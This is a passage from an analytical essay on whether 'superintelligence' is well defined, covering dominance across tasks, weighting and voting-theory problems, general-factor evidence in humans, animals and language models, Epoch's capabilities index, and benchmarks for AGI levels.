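A definition that covers "all" domains doesn't require weighting them, but a machine fails it if there is a single exception. Even a perfect player can't far surpass a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because any careful adult can force a draw. If noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity, Good's ultraintelligent machine is impossible. Ordinary dominance avoids this problem because it allows ties, but "greatly" and "far" rule them out. Those words also require a threshold in each domain, such as how many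 rating points or how many fewer wrong diagnoses would count as a great improvement. The thresholds don't have to be comparable across domains, so the domains still don't need weights.

"Virtually all" is a looser standard than "all." A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* shows a hypothetical superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains, or 85%. People might disagree about whether 85% is "virtually all," but deciding what counts as one domain is a bigger problem.

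Suppose a machine is far ahead of humans in mathematics, programming and writing, but behind them in handling objects. It leads in three of four domains, or 75%. If we split mathematics into ten branches and the machine leads in each, it leads in 12 of 13 domains, or 92%. If we instead split the handling of objects into ten trades and the machine is behind in each, it leads in only 3 of 13, or 23%. Splitting a domain into ten has the same effect on the count as giving it ten times the weight. Requiring a lead in "virtually all" domains, unlike requiring a lead in "all" of them, therefore depends on how we weight them.

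A speaker can avoid this problem by naming the exceptions. "Better than every human at everything on this list except handling objects" claims dominance over a shorter list, and we can check it without counting anything. A claim like this may be trivial, though. A chess engine, for example, dominates every human over a list that contains only winning at chess. The listener can see what is on the shorter list but still has to judge whether it is long and important enough to deserve the word "superintelligence".

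### How "more intelligent" can be true without one correct weighting

Many ordinary words have the same structure. Whether someone is healthy depends on such things as her heart, her muscles and bones, and her freedom from disease, and no doctor has the correct formula for combining them. Yet people say that Suzy is healthier than Bill, and sometimes they are right. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) explains how this is possible for words like "healthy" and discusses "intelligent" as another example.

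In their theory, an *aggregation function* takes everyone's standing in each respect and returns an overall ranking, as a weighted average does. The context of a conversation rules out some functions, such as one that ignores the heart, and leaves a set of *admissible* ones. "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is determinately true if Suzy ranks higher on every admissible function and determinately false if she ranks higher on none. If the admissible functions disagree, the claim is borderline, just as it can be borderline whether someone is tall.

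The same test applies to the four-task table. "B is more intelligent than the human" is true on every weighted average, so it is determinately true. "A is more intelligent than B" is borderline if the set includes both the equal weights and the weights that favour task 4.

A doesn't dominate the human, who does better on task 4. But A scores at least 85 on each of the first three tasks, so if task 4 has weight *w*, A's average is at least 85(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 85 − 55*w*. That is above the human's 50 whenever *w* is less than 7/11, or about 0.64. If nobody in the conversation would give one task out of four that much weight, then A is determinately more intelligent than the human. This standard is probably closer than dominance to how people use the word. It also weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary scores, since two researchers can disagree about every number and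 still agree about who is ahead.

However, the set of admissible functions has no sharp boundary. D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe a series of possible Suzys who all have somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, but each has a slightly healthier heart than the Suzy before her. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but nobody can say which Suzy is the first to be at least as healthy as he is.

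A gradually improving AI would be a similar case. Suppose A's score on task 4 rises from 30 one point at a time, and the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally. If task 4 can have any weight up to 0.4, A is determinately ahead of B once its score passes 40. If the limit is 0.5, its score has to pass 50. No fact seems to make either limit the correct one, so there may be no first day on which A became more intelligent than B.

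Some philosophers describe mixed cases differently. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) develops Ruth Chang's idea that two things can be *on a par*, meaning that each is better in some respects and neither is better overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's theory allows for parity, but they prefer to say that one is at least as good as the other and that it is vague which. The wider dispute is still open, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024) argue, against three philosophers who deny it, that things can be incomparable in value.

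The outcome of the debate over parity matters little for a machine that is ahead on every task, but it affects how we should define dominance. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden points out that many writers use "not worse" when they should use "at least as good". When two things are on a par, neither is worse than the other, and he shows that the looser wording then leads to cycles, in which each thing is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

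D'Ambrosio and Hedden also consider a rule that the linguist Galit Sassoon proposed for "intelligent". Under this rule, someone is intelligent if she reaches a threshold in enough respects, and one person is more intelligent than another if she reaches more of the thresholds. They reject the rule because it can produce a tie even when one system is better at everything. With a threshold of 60, for example, B passes on all four tasks, and so does a system that scores 99 on each, so the rule ranks them as equal.

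Bostrom's definition has the same form, because it requires a superintelligence to pass a threshold, greatly exceeding humans, in enough domains. Given the objection, we can still use the definition to decide which machines are superintelligent, but not which of two superintelligences is more intelligent.

### What voting theory rules out

It would be convenient to have a rule that ranked every agent using only the order in which they finish on each task. One obvious candidate is to let the tasks vote and call the agent that wins more of them the more intelligent. But suppose that three systems finish in these orders:

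| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | P | Q | R |
| Task 2 | Q | R | P |
| Task 3 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on tasks 1 and 3, Q beats R on tasks 1 and 2, and R beats P on tasks 2 and 3. If beating a rival on most tasks makes a system more intelligent than that rival, each system is more intelligent than one rival and less intelligent than the other, so none ranks first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that more ingenious voting rules have faults too. D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt his theorem by treating each dimension of a word as a voter. With a finite number of tasks and at least three agents, no rule that uses only the finishing orders can meet all of these conditions:

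- It ranks all the agents in one consistent order, though it may allow ties.
- It works for every possible set of results.
- It ranks one agent above another if the first wins on every task.
- Its ranking of two agents depends only on how those two performed.
- No single task settles every comparison by itself.

Asking a panel of judges doesn't obviously help. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* (List, 2002) proves a similar theorem for groups whose members each have preferences along several dimensions. The danger there is that one person or one dimension decides everything.

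People use words like "healthier" successfully, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one of Arrow's conditions must fail for such words, not that the words are incoherent. One option is to give up ranking everybody and rely on dominance alone, which leaves A and B unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this would leave far too many pairs unranked to match how people talk, and that seems right for "healthier". It matters less for "superintelligent", because that word applies only to machines that are far ahead.

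Another way out is to use the size of each lead as well as the order. This allows weighted averages, which meet the remaining conditions, but the conditions don't determine which of the infinitely many possible weightings to use. Weighted averages also require us to compare gaps on different tasks, which is harder when the tasks have different kinds of scale. Time in seconds has a true zero, for instance, while a judge of essays may only be able to rank them. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) examine a theorem that seems to rule out combining such different scales, and argue that it depends on too strict a view of measurement.

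One might also deny that a rule has to work for every possible set of results. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that a person is quite unlikely to have extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a ranking of people may not need to cover such a case. They add that weaker versions of this requirement still lead to impossibility theorems. Excluding such cases looks even less promising for AI systems, because Schneider's savants have the kind of uneven profile that would be excluded. A method that ranks people tolerably well might therefore fail once machines are included.

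Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are infinitely many voters, so *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats infinitely many environments as voters on which of two agents is more intelligent. It counts the votes with an *ultrafilter*, a collection of sets of environments that works like a list of winning coalitions. An agent wins if the environments in which it does better form one of those coalitions. With the right kind of ultrafilter, no single environment is a dictator, and any agent that does better in all but a finite number of environments wins, which gives "virtually all" an exact meaning without weighting the environments.

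Mathematicians can prove that such ultrafilters exist but can't write one down. Choosing one would also be arbitrary. The environments that Leike and Hutter built to favour one agent over another have endless variants, since the reward could arrive any number of steps later. Each of two different agents can therefore do better than the other in infinitely many environments, and which agent ranks higher depends on the ultrafilter chosen. On a finite list of tasks, which is all that anyone could test, the method lets a single task decide every comparison.

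### Whether such a machine will exist

Critics of superintelligence often claim both that every ordering of minds is arbitrary and that no machine will ever dominate us. The first claim is conceptual and the second is a prediction, and either could be true without the other. No weighting of the four tasks in the table is uniquely correct, yet B dominates the human. Equally, all minds could have a place on a single scale without any machine ever passing us.

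The conceptual claim has a stronger and a weaker version. The pluralists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe deny that we can rank different kinds of system by intelligence at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny only that we can place them all on a single scale without being arbitrary. Their view still allows us to rank some pairs by dominance. A mind's strangeness doesn't rule out such comparisons. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that on approaches like Legg and Hutter's, an AI can be radically non-human and still be comparable to people in reasoning, planning or learning.

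Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly say that Schneider's hyperintelligence, a category that includes savants, is much more likely than a general superintelligence that can outperform us in virtually all intellectual tasks. This forecast is in tension with their advice to abandon the term "superintelligence", because nobody could say how likely superintelligence was if the term had no meaning.

Their reason is that AI has a different architecture from ours, so humans will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. This is a good reason to expect uneven profiles, but an uneven profile can still be above ours on every task. If A's score on task 4 rose from 30 to 55, its best and worst results would still be 40 points apart, but it would dominate the human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that a long enough list will always include some task on which the machine falls below us. That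 may be true, but it depends on how finely we divide the tasks and on how low the machine's worst results are, which only tests can show. Schneider leaves the question open, suggesting that AI might always be worse than we are at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, but also that a well-designed hybrid system might overcome its deficits and become superintelligent.

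## Whether abilities rise and fall together in humans, animals and AI systems

Schneider's savants are strong at some tasks and weak at others, so their rank depends heavily on which tasks we choose. If agents who did well on one task nearly always did well on the rest, two researchers could choose quite different tasks and still rank the agents in almost the same order.

How well their orders agree depends on the *correlation* between tests, which is 1 if scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if scores on one don't tend to rise or fall with scores on the other.

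Suppose that one researcher gives a group of people ten tests, and another gives the same people ten different tests. Both rescale every test so that its scores have a variance, or spread, of 1, and then add up each person's scores. Suppose also that every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*. Each total then has a variance of 10 + 90*r*, and the covariance between the totals is 100*r*, because each of the ten tests in one set pairs with each of the ten in the other. Dividing 100*r* by 10 + 90*r* gives the correlation between the two totals:

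10*r* / (1 + 9*r*).

| Correlation between tests | Correlation between totals | Pairs of people whom the researchers rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.73 | 0.96 | 9% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.5, the researchers disagree about only one pair in seven. The third step of the argument against superintelligence could still be true, since neither list has special status, but the choice between them would rarely matter.

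The formula assumes that tests on different lists correlate as strongly as tests on the same list. If tests on the same list correlate at *w* and tests on different lists at only *b*, the totals correlate at 10*b*/(1 + 9*w*). With *w* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, that is about 0.12. Each list would seem to measure a single ability, but the two would rank people almost independently, so the choice of list can matter even when the tests within each list correlate strongly.

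### Human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. They summarise it in two main ways. *Principal component analysis* computes the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. *Factor analysis* estimates hidden variables that would account for the correlations. Spearman called the main hidden variable *g*, the general factor.

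Human cognitive tests correlate with each other at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and *g* accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores, according to research reviewed in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts *g*'s share at 40 to 60% and cites a study in which general factors from separate sets of tests correlated above 0.95. So the choice among the kinds of test that psychologists use makes little difference to people's overall ranking.

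Psychologists disagree about why the correlations exist. Some think people differ in one underlying capacity. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested the speed of the nervous system or the efficiency of a particular brain network.

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that test scores correlate because the tests use overlapping sets of mental processes. If the mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50, two tests will share about 25. Their scores will then correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, close to the human average, even though no single capacity is common to all the tests. Process overlap theory, a related modern theory, attributes the correlations mainly to a smaller group of processes that many different tests require, such as those that control attention.

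A third explanation, *mutualism*, is that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words and so reads better, and a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from books.

All three explanations predict positive correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which is right. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes them. Psychometric *g* is enough for ranking people, but for a machine the cause matters more. If *g* is one capacity, a machine with more of it should do better at everything that draws on it. If *g* comes from shared processes or from the way children develop, a machine with different processes and a different history might have no such factor.

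### Animals within and between species

Researchers look for a general factor in animals by giving individuals of one species several tasks. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that a set of five learning tasks in mice has repeatedly produced positive correlations and a first factor that accounts for 38 to 43% of the variation. Most bird species tested give similar results. Song sparrows showed two factors instead of one, though their scores also varied a lot from year to year.

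These shares seem close to the human ones, but they come from only five tasks, and using fewer tasks raises the share. If all the correlations equal *r*, the first principal component of *k* tests accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With five unrelated tests, that is 20%. With five tests, a share of 40% corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.25. At that correlation, two researchers with ten tests each would disagree on 22% of pairs.

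*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes a common standard for a general factor in animals, which requires that every task contribute positively and that the factor explain more than 30% of the variation. With five tasks, a principal component can reach 30% when the average correlation is just 0.125. Chance correlations can also raise the share in small samples, and many samples are small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* mentions three earlier studies, typically of fewer than 20 animals, in which 8, 6 and 12 of 15 correlations, respectively, were below 0.25.

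Overlap between tasks is also a problem in animal studies. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* warns that an apparent general factor may arise because several tasks depend on the same mechanism, such as learning to associate a cue with food. If four of five tasks require animals to learn which colour hides a reward, high correlations among those four show little about the animals' other abilities.

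Researchers write *g* for a factor among individuals of one species and *G* for a factor among species, and one could exist without the other. For example, within each species of bird, the individuals with the best memory for places might also be the quickest learners, while the species with the best memory for places might be slow learners. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the evidence on both kinds of factor in 2017. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues reported in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) that researchers were still debating whether the correlations reflect general intelligence or something else.

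The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among vertebrate species other than humans. A fish that fails a task a rat passes may not have noticed the signal or wanted the reward. Experimenters can change the signal and the reward, but they can't easily exclude every such explanation. The worry is serious because, as Legg and Hutter note, rats learn some things better through smell than sight. This problem affects any estimate of *G*, which requires scores comparable across species.

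### Language models as test-takers

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating models as test-takers and *benchmarks*, the standard tests for AI systems, as the tests. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face, removed near-copies, and analyzed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. Every correlation was positive, the average was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are well above those for humans.

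The difference is partly because many of the tests had hundreds of questions and models don't get tired or distracted, which left little random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in humans.

The tests were also fairly similar. None involved spatial ability, and nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. The three scores for specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test. Ilić and Gignac chose the term "artificial general ability" over "artificial general intelligence", partly because the models might have learned the material without being good at new problems.

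Later work with more recent models gives similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. It treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as an example of what can go wrong when the tests aren't diverse enough.

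Progress over time can also make separate abilities look connected. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Later models likewise tend to be better at everything. Krakauer tested how much this matters using 19 models with published scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he subtracted a straight-line trend over release dates from each benchmark, it still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. So a model that did well on one benchmark for its release date usually did well on the others too.

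Krakauer nevertheless argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then, developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

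Removing the first component from the five benchmarks produces negative correlations by itself, which weakens his other evidence. He finds that most of the correlations left after this step are negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But if all five benchmarks count equally in the component, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit elsewhere. If the leftovers also vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/4. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general one.

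### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses these correlations to put models on a single scale. It reports a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If we treat these medians as the correlations for every pair of benchmarks, models' total scores on ten mathematics tests and on ten coding tests would correlate at 0.84. The two totals would rank about 18% of pairs of models in opposite orders, so the choice of category makes a noticeable but not huge difference.

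The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each model a capability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. Its basic formula for a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 27%, one with 150 about 73%, and one with 160 about 88%. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from models' actual scores. It can therefore compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard tests, through other models and benchmarks that link them.

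The scale's units are arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI reports that the June 2026 version used 41 benchmarks, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

The index can miss abilities that few of its benchmarks test. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index is better at mathematics than its general score would suggest. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity score. The general index contained almost none, so a model could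 have become much better at hacking without much change in its general score.

Distances on the index are harder to interpret than rankings. Epoch intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, as with IQ, the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of each interval. This doesn't affect which of two models ranks higher, but it matters for Bostrom's definition, which requires a superintelligence to exceed humans *greatly*.

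### What remains after the first component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single score leaves out. It covers benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, far less than the 90% that Krakauer found with five benchmarks. All its weights are positive, so it still looks like general capability.

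A second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at *agentic* tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch describes two worlds in which a large first component could arise. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay for work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced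 mathematics.

The difference between these worlds matters most for tasks that nobody is paying for. In the deep world, a model excellent at coding and law should also be good at an obscure task that no developer has considered, while in the contingent world there is no reason to expect that. A pluralist could accept every correlation between benchmarks and attribute it to what customers want rather than to a general intelligence.

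### Whether a factor carries over to other populations

A general factor describes how members of a population differ. It need not describe any one of them, and it can vanish when new members are added. Suppose four people have chess scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and diagnosis scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is exactly 1. Now add four copies of a chess engine that scores 10 at chess and 0 at diagnosis. The correlation among all eight is about −0.81, although the four people's scores have not changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that anyone can alter a population of AI systems this way, because the systems are easy to copy.

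Finding *g* among humans and a general factor among language models doesn't establish that one factor covers both. Abilities can be perfectly correlated within each of two groups even if every member of one group is better at arithmetic, and worse at folding laundry, than every member of the other. Comparing a machine with a human then depends on the differences between the groups, which neither factor measures. This is a serious problem for using human *g* to show that superintelligence needs no list of tasks.

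Language models' scores on different tests may also correlate for reasons specific to them. Most of the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work to improve their scores on popular benchmarks. Students who all studied from the same textbook might show a similar pattern, with those who read more of it doing better on every chapter's test. Their scores wouldn't tell us how they would do on a subject the textbook doesn't cover.

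The benchmarks are also a small, deliberate selection from a huge number of possible tasks. People generally write them to test skills that they value and can score automatically, and Epoch looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scores therefore still applies. High correlations show that a ranking will hold when the benchmarks change within that selection, but not that it will hold for tasks outside it, such as the desert ant's task or caring for a frightened patient.

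### Predicting scores on unseen tasks

Defenders of a general score can reply that its origin doesn't matter if it predicts how agents will do on tasks that weren't used to calculate it. A doctor can use body temperature to predict who will be ill tomorrow without a complete theory of fever. If ECI predicted performance on almost any new task, it would be useful whether the world was deep or contingent.

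Epoch says that the scores its index predicts match the actual ones very well, but this is a fairly weak test because the index was fitted to those same scores. A better test is to compare the index with an outside measure, such as the one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Notes on Epoch's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describe a regression that relates the combined capability score to METR's results. The combined score explained more of the variation than the median single benchmark, which explained 62%. Some single benchmarks did better than the combined score, but at most 13 models overlapped with METR's, so this may have been chance.

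This result supports the combined score, but the spread of release dates makes the prediction easier. METR measured models from 2019 to late 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Predicting the order of several models from the same month would be a harder test. According to the notes, Epoch's predictions for individual benchmarks also sometimes miss badly, and the misses form patterns, so something besides general capability and noise affects the scores.

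Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they can't have seen in training, to see whether their scores follow general capability. This would be the most direct test of whether the world is deep or contingent. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias any sample of new tests.

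### Generality without a population

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure each agent separately, so they don't need a population. They distinguish *capability*, which is roughly how difficult a problem an agent can solve, from *generality*, which is how consistently it solves the easier ones. An assistant that handles every simple request but no difficult ones is more general, but less capable, than a program that proves deep theorems and fails at counting.

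Their method starts with a measure of difficulty, *h*. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems at difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ. To find its generality, they multiply ψ(*h*) by *h* and take the area under that curve, which they call *M*. The agent's *spread* is

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²),

and its generality is 1/*S*. Suppose that difficulties run from 0 to 10 and that three agents have these results:

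| Agent | Problems solved | Capability | *M* | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | all up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Erratic | half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Inverted | none up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 |

All three have the same capability, but their generality differs. On a normalised scale from −1 to 1, Steady scores 1, Erratic scores 0 and Inverted scores −1. Adding other agents to the test doesn't change these values, provided that the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on how other agents perform.

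This measure can detect consistency that factor analysis misses. When 496 people attempted 23 maze puzzles, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation. Yet average normalised generality was 0.31, and some people were very general. In a test with letter sequences, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some hard ones but failed on simple sequences of other kinds. They were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 humans who took the test.

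Capability and generality were only weakly related in most of the other comparisons, which included rats, orangutans, chess programs and video-game players. The main exception was recognising distorted images of objects, where the correlation was 0.92 and humans came first on both measures, ahead of macaques and six types of neural network.

An agent with maximum generality solves every problem up to its own limit of difficulty. If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one therefore solves every problem the other solves. A perfectly general machine with a higher limit than any human would dominate every perfectly general human in this sense, so we could rank it above them without deciding how to weight the problems.

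But this requires a single order of difficulty for everybody, and the choice of order can change the result. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two reasonable measures of difficulty. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one measure and a support vector machine under the other. Humans and machines may differ much more than this in what they find difficult, as Moravec's paradox suggests. A machine that multiplies huge numbers but can't fold a towel will look erratic if we order problems by how hard humans find them, but the human may look erratic if we order them by how much computation they need.

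## Which humans an AI system is compared with

Even if everyone agreed on a list of tasks, how to score them and which were hardest, "better than humans at everything on the list" would still be incomplete, because humans differ so much in ability. A program that diagnoses fevers might do better than most adults, who have never studied medicine, but worse than a typical doctor. Or it might do better than a typical doctor but worse than the best specialist in tropical diseases.

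"Humans" could mean at least five things: the median adult, the median person who has the skill, the best single person overall, the best person at each task, or many people working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. It adds that a system as good as a human expert across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, between those two definitions.

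Comparing an AI system with the best person overall is different from comparing it with the best person at each task. The world's best decathlete would lose almost all ten events to specialists, so a robot could beat the decathlon champion without beating the specialist in any event. Naming the best decathlete also requires deciding how much each event counts, which isn't necessary for naming the highest jumper.

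In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing multi-step plans. He meant that its business plans would be better than any individual's on average, across all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, not that it would beat the best human in each field. Suppose three consultants each specialize in a different industry, scoring 95 in their own and 40 in the other two, and a program scores 80 in all three. The program's average of 80 is higher than each consultant's average of about 58, but the specialist outscores it in every industry.

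### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by the share of people they outperform, using the same levels for narrow and general systems.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
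| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | Stockfish |

A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and one that reaches the Superhuman level is a superintelligence. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

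The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so an evaluator would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels much more demanding for rare skills, relative to the whole population. If 2% of adults can program, a Competent system would have to match the median programmer, who is at the 99th percentile of all adults. If 90% of adults can read, it would have to match the median reader, who is only at the 55th.

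The comparison also depends on who counts as having the skill. The median chess player is weak if we count everyone who knows the rules, and much stronger if we count only people who play in tournaments. Ngo compares AI with experts because he thinks laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding isn't well defined.

Probably no human is Competent in this general sense, because they would have to be at least a median programmer, a median translator, a median lawyer and so on through most cognitive skills. Each median comes from a different group of people, and nobody belongs to all of these groups.

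### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Shane Legg, who defined universal intelligence with Hutter and co-wrote the levels paper, described a different scale in a Google DeepMind podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). *Minimal AGI* can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. *Full AGI* can do everything that human cognition can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence goes far beyond that, though Legg says every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

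Legg sets the lowest level where he does because a lower bar would admit systems that fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher bar would exclude many people. He also finds that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive often define it differently, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen. His own dates also depend on the definition. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

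He would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the system attempts thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team gets a month or two to look inside the system and search for any cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. If they find one, the system fails. Morris and colleagues are more lenient. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual humans don't perform consistently across all tasks either.

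Legg's test seems to exclude many people, which is what he wanted to avoid. Suppose the first stage has 1,000 tasks and 99% of people can do any given one. If success on each task were independent of success on the others, only about one person in 23,000 would pass them all. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but the second stage would be hard for anybody. A team with two months to study one woman would very likely find something that most people can do and she can't, such as remembering faces or telling red from green.

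Legg can fairly reply that the test is for machines, and that a machine whose failures are so hard to find is general enough for practical purposes. But the test then requires a machine with no surprising gaps, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person.

### Above the median on everything

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring AI systems on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a similar comparison, the "well-educated adult".

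Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system might match fewer than half of the people on all ten, because someone who reasons worse than the system may have a better memory.

A person chosen at random has a one in two chance of being above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, her chance of being above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. With twenty faculties it would be about one in a million. If the faculties were perfectly correlated, half of all people would be above the median on all of them, however many there were.

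Human test scores fall between these extremes, with an average correlation of nearly 0.5. If the correlation is exactly 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, a person's scores on the ten faculties can be modeled with eleven independent random numbers drawn from the same bell curve. Her score on each faculty is a different one of the first ten numbers minus the eleventh. Any two scores then correlate at 0.5 because they share the eleventh number. She is above the median on all ten faculties only if the eleventh number is the smallest, which happens one time in eleven.

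| Correlation between faculties | Above the median on all ten | Above the median on all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

If the correlation is 0.5, a system barely above the median on all ten is better than about one person in eleven on all ten, and worse than about one in eleven on all ten. Each of the other nine beats it at some things and loses to it at others. So a person who is median on everything is fairly unusual, and a system at that level is clearly ahead of far fewer than half of us.

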